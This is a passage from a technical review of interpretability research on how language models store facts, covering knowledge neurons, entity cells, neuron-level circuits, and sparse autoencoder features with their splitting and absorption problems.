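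A layer's output also usually depends on many neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's combined output was not the top token of any single neuron. In the exceptions, the token was often a common word such as "the", or the input was very short. The memory analogy therefore describes each neuron's contribution well, but it doesn't imply that one neuron supplies the answer.

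### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied facts rather than patterns. They used BERT, a model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all. BERT fills in blanks using the text on both sides, so a typical prompt is "The capital of Ireland is ___". They searched at the position of the blank, not at the name "Ireland", for the neurons that contribute most to the answer "Dublin".

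Their method is integrated gradients. Let *a* be a neuron's activation in a normal run, and let *P*(*z*) be the probability of the right answer when the neuron is held at *z*. The derivative *P*′(*a*) shows how a tiny change in the neuron would affect the answer. It can be close to zero even for an important neuron, for example when the probability has levelled off near its maximum. So the method follows the neuron all the way up from zero and adds up the derivatives:

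score = *a* ∫₀¹ *P*′(α*a*) dα

Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps, but for a single neuron it has an exact value. Substituting *z* = α*a* turns it into the integral of *P*′(*z*) from 0 to *a*, which is *P*(*a*) − *P*(0). If the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the neuron switched off, the neuron's score is 0.15.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one. Some of these respond to the wording rather than the fact, so they compared about nine paraphrases per relation and counted a neuron as a *knowledge neuron* if it passed for enough of them. They started by requiring 70% of the paraphrases, then raised or lowered that threshold until the average fact had between two and five neurons. The result, 4.13 neurons per fact, is therefore partly a consequence of how they set the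 threshold, not an independent discovery that facts occupy about four neurons.

Across 27,738 facts from 34 relations, most of the knowledge neurons were in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with only 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only because they were highly active had almost no effect. The increase is better evidence than the drop, because the score used to select knowledge neurons already measures how much probability is lost without them.

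Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on new text from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 in passages that contained both the subject and the answer (with the answer masked), and 0.019 in passages about the subject alone. For Dublin, the neurons responded strongly to sentences that call it Ireland's capital and weakly to one that recommends it to tourists, so their activation depends on more than whether both names are present.

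The approach also works on larger models. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) applied it to Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, with questions that combine two facts, such as who chairs the company that makes the Holden Caprice. The experimenters used simple questions to locate the neurons for each fact, then switched off both sets while the model answered the combined question. The models then got wrong 64–92% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, compared with 4–26% when equally many random neurons were switched off. The 26% figure, for LLaMA2-7B, is more than one would expect from losing a handful of neurons, so the sets may not be very small.

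### Erasing citizenship and occupation

Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations, including the two closest to nationality and political office. For each relation, they found the 20 neurons that appeared most often across its facts and set their output vectors to zero. They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as the model gives less probability to the right answers.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change | Change for other relations |
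|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +36.7% | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +128.2% | +4.3% |
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +106.6% | +1.1% |
| Work location | 58.0 | 140.0 | +141.2% | +10.1% |

The damage is fairly specific, which is the best argument here for the neuron view. But BERT had little knowledge of people's occupations to erase, which the percentages don't show. Perplexity is one divided by the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right answer, so erasure lowered the typical probability of the right occupation from 0.04% to 0.02%.

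For citizenship, the probability fell from about 3.6% to 2.6%. This was the relation on which BERT performed best, and the one affected least. Most of the model's ability to name a person's country remained without those 20 neurons.

It is also unclear what these neurons did. Dai and colleagues chose them because they recur across facts about many people's citizenship. A neuron that matters for both French and Peruvian people is unlikely to distinguish them. It might just make country names more likely whenever the sentence calls for one.

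Changing individual facts was harder. Dai and colleagues tried to replace one answer with another by subtracting the old answer's token vector from the output vectors of a fact's knowledge neurons and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

### The same method finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on a rule of grammar rather than a fact: "this" and "that" go with singular nouns, and "these" and "those" with plural ones. In BERT, the method traced this rule to two neurons. It found one for every pair of a plural noun with "these" or "those", and the other for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that".

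Niu and colleagues conclude that the plural neuron reflects how often words occur together, a pattern that only resembles a rule of grammar. Switching the neuron off also made words like "several" and "both" less likely, although the search had not used them, which fits a neuron for grammatical number. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which appears more often with plurals but can also go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting").

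This result shows that the method can't distinguish a neuron that records a fact from one that favours a class of words, which makes it more plausible that the citizenship neurons merely favour country names. It doesn't refute the neuron view by itself, because a model could hold both facts and grammar in neurons, and the method would then find both.

The size of the effects is a bigger problem for the original thesis. Switching off the two number neurons shifted probabilities but reversed BERT's choice between singular and plural forms in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues (2023), who used knowledge neurons to edit two other models, T5-XL and GPT-J. The edits produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

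Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME changes the weights of an MLP in a middle layer, after which the model nearly always gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. But when they edited GPT-2 XL to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", the model still called Ottawa the capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa". In another case, an edited model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues argue that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

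How strongly these editing failures count against storage in MLPs depends on whether the model stores each direction of a fact separately. If "Canada → Ottawa" and "Ottawa → Canada" are separate associations, editing one should leave the other unchanged, and both could still be in MLP weights. The failures do rule out the possibility that the edited weights hold the fact as a single item that the model uses whenever the fact matters. ROME also changes a whole weight matrix, so its failures provide little evidence about individual neurons.

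The location of the knowledge neurons suggests a more modest role. They sit mostly in the top layers and act where the answer comes out, whereas the tracing experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J found that MLPs add a subject's attributes much earlier, at the subject's name. *Darkness Visible* (2026) examined a late MLP, at layer 11 of the model it studied, on 160 factual prompts. The MLP mostly strengthened or corrected predictions that were already in the stream. When the context left few possibilities, it had some success (11%) at supplying answers itself. If BERT's top layers work similarly, many knowledge neurons amplify facts that the model has already retrieved.

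Some neurons have a large and fairly specific effect on particular answers, but the evidence does not support the thesis's claim that a fact resides in about four neurons.

### Entity cells

The most direct recent evidence for the neuron view comes from studying how a model processes the name rather than how it produces the answer. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has "grandmother cells", single neurons that respond to one particular person. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched language models for equivalent neurons, which they call *entity cells*.

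Researchers used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Because the attribute comes first in these prompts, it can affect the vector at the name. A neuron whose activation stays the same across the prompts therefore responds to the person more than to the attribute.

Neurons differ a lot in how active they usually are, so Yona and colleagues first expressed each activation in standard units. From the activation *a* they subtracted the neuron's mean over 399 generic prompts and divided by its standard deviation over the same prompts, which gives *z*. They then ranked all the neurons by

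*S* = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*)

where both statistics are taken over the prompts about one entity. A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 100. One with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 6 scores only 24, because it is less steady. The top neuron is the candidate entity cell.

The candidates came from 200 well-known entities: 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 others, mostly films and television series. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5. The ranking does not favour early layers, so this result reflects where the steadiest responses occur. It fits the idea that the model links a name to an entity before adding facts about that entity.

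Yona and colleagues acknowledge that using only two prompts per entity weakens the ranking. Two values can be nearly equal by chance, which makes the standard deviation tiny and the score huge, and this could happen in any of the model's about half a million neurons. A high rank is therefore only a reason to test a neuron.

The first test, suppression, multiplies the neuron's activation by a factor that goes from 1 down to −3. For Obama's cell (neuron 10,941 in layer 2), this reduced the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123 on a normalised scale. Recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed, meaning that suppression substantially reduced recall for the right entity without disrupting the model in general. These include the cells for Lincoln, Jefferson, Obama and Trump. The cells for George Washington, James Madison and George W. Bush failed.

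A factor of −3 makes the neuron write the opposite of its usual vector at three times the strength, which goes further than removing the neuron. This could cancel information about Obama that other neurons had written. The test therefore shows that the neuron's direction matters a great deal for Obama, but not that the neuron is the only one to write along it.

**Injection.** The second test asks whether the cell is enough to bring the facts back. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They gave X the average activations of an entity at the relevant layer and then changed one neuron. If *m* is that neuron's average activation and *v* is its activation at the real name, they set it to

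*m* + α(*v* − *m*)

With α = 1, the neuron has the value it would have at "Obama". An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's top five.

This experiment used only the 131 cells that passed the suppression test, with two questions for each entity. Even with the real name, the model answered only 109 of these 262 questions correctly, and the main result is based on those 109 alone. Injecting the entity's own cell recovered 69 of the 109 answers (63.3%). Injecting a different entity's cell recovered two (1.8%), as did using the average activations alone.

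The contrast is striking for a change to one neuron, but it depends on trying nine values of α between 1 and 200 for each entity and keeping whichever worked best. Yona and colleagues say that this could make the results too optimistic and that the next step should be a test with one fixed value. The starting point also helps, because the average activations already make X resemble the name of something, so changing the neuron only has to determine which thing X names.

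Different forms of a name often activate the same neuron. This was true of most misspellings of "Barack Obama", of "Paris" in several scripts, and of the short and full names of the FBI. This suggests that the neuron identifies an entity and not just a string of letters. But Troy and Helen of Troy also have the same top neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The two names in each pair end in the same word, which is where Yona and colleagues measured the activations. Some neurons may therefore respond to a word, in any script or spelling, and identify an entity only when that word is enough to do so.

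Results in other models were weaker. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, as expected, since it started from the same weights. The newer Qwen3-8B also had its steadiest neurons in early layers, but changing them had less consistent effects. Outside the Qwen family, most of the cells failed. For the table below, the experimenters could inject up to five cells per entity. An entity passes injection if its cells restore at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and clearly outperform both controls.

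| Model | Cells that pass suppression, out of 200 | Entities that then pass injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Of the same 200 famous entities, 75 pass both tests in Qwen2.5-7B and five pass both in Llama-3.1-8B. The other models may spread an entity over several neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss. Either way, entity cells are not a general feature of how language models represent well-known people and places.

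### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

A weaker version of the neuron view allows many neurons per answer, as long as they are a small fraction of the model's neurons and we can tell what they do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for this version in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They use "circuit" to mean a small part of the model that is responsible for a particular behaviour.

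Arora and colleagues' main test is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should score "have" above "has". To evaluate a circuit, they keep its neurons as they are and set all the others to their average activations. Suppose the full model scores "have" 4 points above "has", and the difference is 0 when every neuron is at its average. If the difference is 3.6 with only the circuit intact, the circuit recovers 90% of the behaviour. They call this percentage faithfulness, but it is a different measure from the faithfulness of an LRE. They also check that the behaviour disappears when only the circuit's neurons are set to their averages.

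About 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests, and around 100 were enough to control the model's choice. This helps explain the results of Niu and colleagues. Two neurons can respond very cleanly to grammatical number and still determine the model's choice in only a few cases if a couple of hundred others also contribute. The models and the grammatical rules differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

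Earlier work had found much larger circuits and concluded that neurons were the wrong units. Arora and colleagues attribute this result to two choices. One was measuring each coordinate of the vector that the MLP adds to the stream instead of the activations of the MLP's neurons. Using activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, as one would expect if the axes of the stream are mostly arbitrary while φ gives each neuron's own axis a special role.

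The other choice was integrated gradients, the same family of methods that Dai and colleagues used. With it, circuits of SAE features were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers for a given input. This makes the contributions add up properly and takes one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, circuits of neurons were no larger than circuits of SAE features. So the apparent advantage of SAEs on this task came at least partly from how researchers had measured importance. Neurons also have the practical advantage of being part of the model, whereas an SAE reconstructs the model's vectors with some error.

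Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. To answer, the model has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. After excluding 12 neurons by hand, they were left with 257 that each contributed at least 0.5% of the total score of the top five answers. They picked 23 of these whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six clusters: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

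They then multiplied the activations in each cluster by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six clusters, all except "state", this changed the model's top answer in the way the cluster's label suggests. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" cluster made the model name the capitals of other states.

The example is good evidence that the model takes an intermediate step through Texas and that a few neurons can control that step. It is weaker evidence about what each neuron represents, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by their descriptions and the factor by its results. The descriptions are also broader than the labels. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other responds to various places in Texas. One of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words that end in "un". None of them appears to store the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

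Changing the activation of the most influential neuron in the "say a capital" cluster was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 such questions. The neuron affects what kind of answer the model gives, for Texas and for other states. The 20 neurons that Dai and colleagues removed to erase citizenship may have had a similar role.

### What one neuron per fact would require

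Counting rules out the strongest form of the neuron view, in which each neuron holds only one fact. Dai and colleagues assigned an average of 4.13 neurons to each of 27,738 facts, which makes about 115,000 assignments in BERT, a model with 36,864 neurons. The average neuron would have to serve about three facts, even if it did nothing else and BERT knew no other facts.

Dedicated neurons can work in principle. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives an explicit design that recalls every fact correctly by reserving three neurons for each possible pair of a subject and an attribute. For 1,000 people and 200 countries, this design needs 600,000 neurons, more than the 458,752 in Mistral-7B. Reserving three neurons each for only the true pairs would take far fewer, but Mistral-7B would still run out at about 153,000 facts, with no neurons left for grammar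 or anything else.

Storing one fact per neuron would also waste most of each neuron. A BERT neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights. A neuron that recorded only one person's nationality would use all 1,536 to store less than eight bits, the information needed to pick one country out of 200. Trained models seem to use their weights much more efficiently. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews research reporting that the number of facts they store grows with their size at the best rate that theory allows. With one neuron per fact, each fact would take more weights as the residual stream got wider, so the model would fall short of that rate.

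Having one neuron per person takes far fewer neurons than having one per fact, because the same neuron can be used for every fact about that person. But layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B have only about 114,000 neurons, which also have to process ordinary words. Famous people might have dedicated neurons while everyone else shares them, but this is a guess, because Yona and colleagues tested only popular entities.

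A knowledge neuron was supposed to hold a particular fact, but an entity cell does not. When Yona and colleagues suppressed Obama's cell, the model became worse at recalling facts about him in general. When they injected it, the words of the question determined which fact the model gave. His nationality and his presidency would both depend on this one neuron, so it can't be what distinguishes them. Its output vector may already contain both facts in readable form, or it may only identify him so that later layers can add them.

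Yona and colleagues tried to change one fact about Obama, his wife's name, while preserving his birthplace, party and presidency. A single neuron was too limited for this edit because it has only one activation to adjust and its output vector always points the same way. They therefore left the neuron alone and trained a new vector to add to the residual stream at the same layer.

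## The view that facts are carried by sparse learned features

Researchers looking for neurons that each stand for one thing mostly found *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, as superposition predicts. Many concluded that neurons were the wrong units but still hoped that the right ones existed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit in it breaks down into smaller ones). With a canonical set, one could list the units active at "Obama" and find "American" and "president" among them.

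### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector *x* from the residual stream at one chosen layer and computes an activation for each feature on its list:

*fᵢ* = ReLU(*wᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)

It then tries to rebuild *x* from the features' directions *dᵢ* and a constant vector *c*:

*x̂* = *c* + Σ *fᵢdᵢ*

These are the formulas of an MLP, so an SAE is in effect a very wide feed-forward layer whose task is to reproduce its own input. When the list of directions (the dictionary) is longer than the vector, there are countless ways to do this. Training chooses among them by minimising

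‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*‖*dᵢ*‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to the length of the vector it contributes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, include the length ‖*dᵢ*‖ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by pairing tiny activations with long directions. Together, the penalty and the ReLU leave most features at exactly zero on any one token.

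This account is as linear as the one behind LREs and probes. The ReLU affects which features are active, but the reconstruction is still a weighted sum of fixed directions. The SAE view adds the claim that each vector is a sum of a few discrete units, and that the model reuses the same units across names and sentences. A linear map for nationality can succeed even if this claim is false, because the countries could occupy a subspace in which no particular direction is special.

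### Features for people and places

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's vectors. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest SAE never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

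*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports features for people, including Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin, and for countries, including Rwanda, Canada, Belgium and Iceland. Many of the country features respond to descriptions of the country as well as to its name. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was, on average, the most active feature in the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Russian, Greek and several other languages. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge.

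Most of these features do not correspond to single neurons. In a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. A feature could still reflect the combined output of a small group of neurons.

Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated how well the text fitted the feature's label for about 1,000 activations of each of four features. Strong activations fitted very well and weak ones less so. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that a name like "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" gives a false sense of security, because most of the time that the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that weak activations matter less, because the largest ones have the most influence on the model. For facts, though, weak activations could be misleading,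 since a slightly active "Canada" feature at someone's name might reflect citizenship, a job in Toronto or a career in ice hockey.

A fact connects a subject to an object, so finding a feature for a subject such as Lincoln and another for a possible object such as Canada doesn't yet show how the model represents facts. Templeton and colleagues came closer with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how far the score for "Sacramento" fell relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team.

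When the prompt asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the features for Bryant and the Lakers again had the largest effects, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. Which Bryant-related features matter therefore depends on the question. Looking only at the most active features would not have made this obvious, since the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and they found no interesting intermediate steps for some other prompts.

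### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a chain of this kind more closely in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin, or it could have first identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital.

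Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE reproduces the vector it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the input to an MLP and learns to produce the MLP's output. Its features can therefore stand in for neurons, which lets a researcher trace how one feature contributes to another. This transcoder had 30 million features and was cross-layer, meaning that a feature in one layer could also write to the outputs of later MLPs. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method. The researchers replaced the model's MLPs with the transcoder, calculated which features contributed to "Austin", and grouped those with related meanings.

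The resulting diagram shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to favour "Austin". A more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" operates alongside this two-step path.

The diagram describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those that favour naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps that replaced Texas with something other than a US state needed larger activations.

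Other models seem to take similar steps. *ADAG* (2026) uses the same question to test an automatic method for describing circuits. It notes that the chains in Claude Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B look very similar, although Arora and colleagues found the Llama chain among neurons. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) works with Gemma-2-2B, which has a public transcoder dictionary of about 2.5 million features. The method generates variants of a prompt that keep its structure but name different entities. These variants are useful for checking a feature's label, since a feature for Texas should stay active for other Texan cities and turn off for Oakland.

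Learned features also showed that a model can recognise a name without recalling a fact about it, a distinction that linear maps for single relations miss. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that favour declining to answer, and they are active by default when a user asks a question. They stay active for an invented name, Michael Batkin. Features associated with the basketball player Michael Jordan activate "known entity" features, which turn off the features for declining. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known entity" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. The same distinction may explain an error that occurred without intervention, when the model recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy but credited him with a well-known paper that he did not write.

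Even in the Jordan prompt, two routes support "basketball". One depends on the features for Jordan, while the other starts from the word "sport" and makes sports in general more likely. In the Dallas example, one of the "Texas" features responds to law and government in Texas. Its meaning is clear enough, but it combines a place with a topic, which one would not expect of an atomic unit.

### Two dictionaries for the same four people

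The four vectors from the opening section show why an SAE might learn such combinations. There, nationality had the direction (1, 1) and office had the direction (1, −1). An American president was their sum, (2, 0). SAE activations can't be negative, so each end of a direction needs its own feature. One dictionary could therefore contain "American" (1, 1), "French" (−1, −1), "president" (1, −1) and "not president" (−1, 1). Two of these features are active for each person, and they reconstruct all four vectors exactly.

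Another dictionary of the same size has one feature for each type of person. "American president" points along (1, 0), "American, not president" along (0, 1), and so on. Its reconstructions are also exact, but only one feature is active at a time.

The penalty for each person is λ(√2 + √2), or about 2.83λ, with the first dictionary and 2λ with the second. The second is smaller for the same reason that a diagonal path across a field is shorter than walking along two sides. Training will therefore favor a single unit for "American president" over separate units for "American" and "president", even though we built the vectors from nationality and office.

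A limited dictionary size favors shared attribute features instead. 250 attribute features could describe every combination of 200 countries and 50 offices, while a separate feature for each combination would require 10,000. A small dictionary therefore has to reuse features across people, but a large one has room for separate features for common combinations. Leask and colleagues describe the same incentive and conclude that the features in a larger dictionary are not necessarily more basic.

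A linear readout gives the same result with either dictionary, because both reconstruct the same vectors. It can recover nationality from the second dictionary's output even though no single unit in that dictionary represents nationality.

Swapping features also can't show which dictionary is right. To turn the American president into the French one with the first dictionary, we remove (1, 1) and add (−1, −1). With the second, we remove (2, 0) and add (0, −2). Both change the vector by (−2, −2), so the model's later layers receive the same input. The swap from Texas to California is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, but it would have worked just as well if the "Texas" group had contained different units with the same sum.

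### Splitting and absorption

Real dictionaries change with size in roughly this way, which is called *feature splitting*. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the 1-million-feature dictionary has one feature for San Francisco. The 4-million-feature dictionary has two and the 34-million-feature dictionary has eleven, each for something more specific. Splitting is a problem for anyone looking for a single feature for a city, but someone who finds all the pieces can add them up.

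*Absorption* causes more trouble. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *A is for Absorption* that it arises when one feature implies another, as being Barack Obama implies being American. Suppose "American" has one direction of length 1, and what is specific to Obama has a perpendicular direction of the same length. Activating both features gives a sparsity penalty of 2. A single Obama feature that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of √2, about 1.41. Training therefore favors an SAE that puts Obama's nationality into the Obama feature and leaves the "American" feature off at his name. The "American" feature would then respond to Americans in general, but with unexplained exceptions.

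Chanin and colleagues first confirmed the effect in a small simulation. They placed four artificial features in a 50-dimensional space and trained a four-feature SAE on their sums. When the artificial features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When the second could occur only together with the first, the SAE's version of the first turned off whenever the second was present, and its version of the second pointed in the direction of their sum.

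For language models, the experimenters chose a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one feature appeared to mean "starts with S", but it stayed off for the word "short", while a separate feature for "short" was on. The "short" feature's direction matched that of a linear probe for initial S only about a fifth as well as the main feature's did, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting the "short" feature to zero had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the experimenters removed the part of the feature that lay along the probe's direction, setting the rest to zero had no significant effect, so the model was using the first-letter information in that feature.

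They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. None of the first-letter features in the public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B was as accurate as a trained linear probe.

First letters aren't facts about people, so the rate of absorption could be different for nationality. But the simulation and the accompanying proof depend only on one feature implying another, and facts about individuals have that structure throughout, so it is reasonable to expect absorption in a dictionary with a feature for Obama.

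### Dictionaries that disagree

Larger SAEs divide some of the features in smaller ones more finely, but they also capture information that the smaller ones miss. Leask and colleagues found this by moving features between SAEs of different sizes, using eight for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Gemma-2-2B. Adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one sometimes improved the reconstruction because the feature carried information the smaller SAE lacked. In other cases it made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already covered the same information and now counted it twice. To predict which would happen, they compared the new feature's direction with those of the existing features. In GPT-2, features whose closest match had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to help.

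Very large dictionaries seem to be incomplete too, like the smaller ones. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the 34-million-feature dictionary. Whether a city, animal, food or chemical element had its own feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in a sample similar to the SAE's training data. They estimated that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active features. Most people with a known nationality are probably mentioned less often than London boroughs, so they would have no feature of their own.

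However, information can be present even when it has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. On a first reading of the SAE view, one would expect every fact to be described by combining features in this way.

Leask and colleagues found that some features in their larger SAEs each resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations. To separate the parts, they trained a second SAE on the directions the first had learned. It split a feature for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

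That decomposition is the closest published parallel to the "American president" unit. The larger dictionary describes the person with one feature, whose direction includes parts for a country and an occupation. The labels for such parts are loose. Einstein was born in Germany but became a Swiss citizen and later an American one, so "Germany" may stand for an association, a birthplace or a nationality. The second SAE also has a sparsity objective, so its own parts are not guaranteed to be atomic.

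Dictionaries can differ even when their sizes match. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs from different random starting points, across several models, layers and designs, and found that only some features recurred. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its title that "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility", meaning that an SAE can perform well without learning the same features each time it is trained.

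### Replies and newer designs

Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the stable features carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, the unstable features also tend to lie in the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run, though their directions within those subspaces differ. The two dictionaries for the four people likewise cover the same plane with different directions. Pooling distinct features from several runs gave SAEs that were more stable and explained as much variance as before.

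This reply weakens the original claim, because if only the subspace is reproducible, the facts in that region have a linear representation but no canonical units.

Newer SAE designs change how training keeps features sparse. TopK SAEs keep only the *k* largest activations for each token and set the rest to zero, instead of penalizing activation size. BatchTopK applies the limit to the average over many tokens, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero when its activation is below a learned threshold, which should remove many of the weak activations that make labels unreliable.

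With *k* = 2, using a second feature for each of the four people would add no sparsity penalty, so training would have no reason to prefer "American president" to "American" plus "president". But a real subject vector may combine far more attributes than *k* allows, and then merging two of them leaves room for a third. That may be why Chanin and colleagues still found absorption in TopK SAEs. Most of the public SAEs they tested used JumpReLU, so its threshold doesn't prevent absorption either.

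Matryoshka SAEs address the incentive more directly. Training requires the first part of the dictionary to give a good reconstruction on its own, then a larger part that includes it, and so on. Suppose the first two features must describe the four people. If the constant is (−2, 0), the French non-president, then "American" can add (2, 2) and "president" can add (2, −2), which reconstructs everyone exactly. Two features for types of people would each cover one person, and the other two people would share the constant and be indistinguishable. The nested requirement therefore favours the attributes here. But whoever trains the SAE must choose the sizes of the nested parts, which influences which attributes come out as basic.

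Researchers can also train an SAE to find chosen concepts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compares TopK SAEs with SAEs whose training rewards them for matching known concepts, such as a particular word in the role of a sentence's subject. As expected, the guided SAEs matched those concepts better. This suggests that some of the mismatch comes from the SAE's objective rather than the model's vectors. However, guidance requires labels, and researchers who have labels for nationality could simply train a probe.

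The most practical defence of learned features accepts that they are not canonical units. *Position* (2025) argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, and Lindsey and colleagues value learned features because finding them doesn't require a hypothesis in advance. Nobody would have trained a probe for "known entity" without first suspecting that the model distinguished known entities from unknown ones, whereas we already know to look for nationality and office.

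Another doubt about atomic features may remain even with a better training objective. SAEs encourage a description in separate pieces, but related meanings may overlap for good reason. Kozlowski and colleagues transformed a model's token vectors to remove the correlations between their main axes. The directions for scales such as kind–cruel then agreed about 20% less well with human ratings. They interpret the overlap as partly meaningful and not just a side effect of limited space. If French nationality and the French language overlap in a similar way, a dictionary could split them into "French citizen" and "French speaker", or into a shared "French" part and two remainders, and neither split might match the model's own representation better than the other.

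### What the reconstruction leaves out

All of these dictionaries leave an error, *x* − *x̂*. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, it could account for up to 35% of the variance. We can't infer from that percentage how many facts are missing, because variance measures the size of a contribution, not its importance. Suppose nationality moves a vector 10 units either way along one axis, office moves it 1 unit either way along a perpendicular axis, and all combinations are equally common. An SAE that reconstructs nationality and ignores office would explain 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%, but lose every fact about office.

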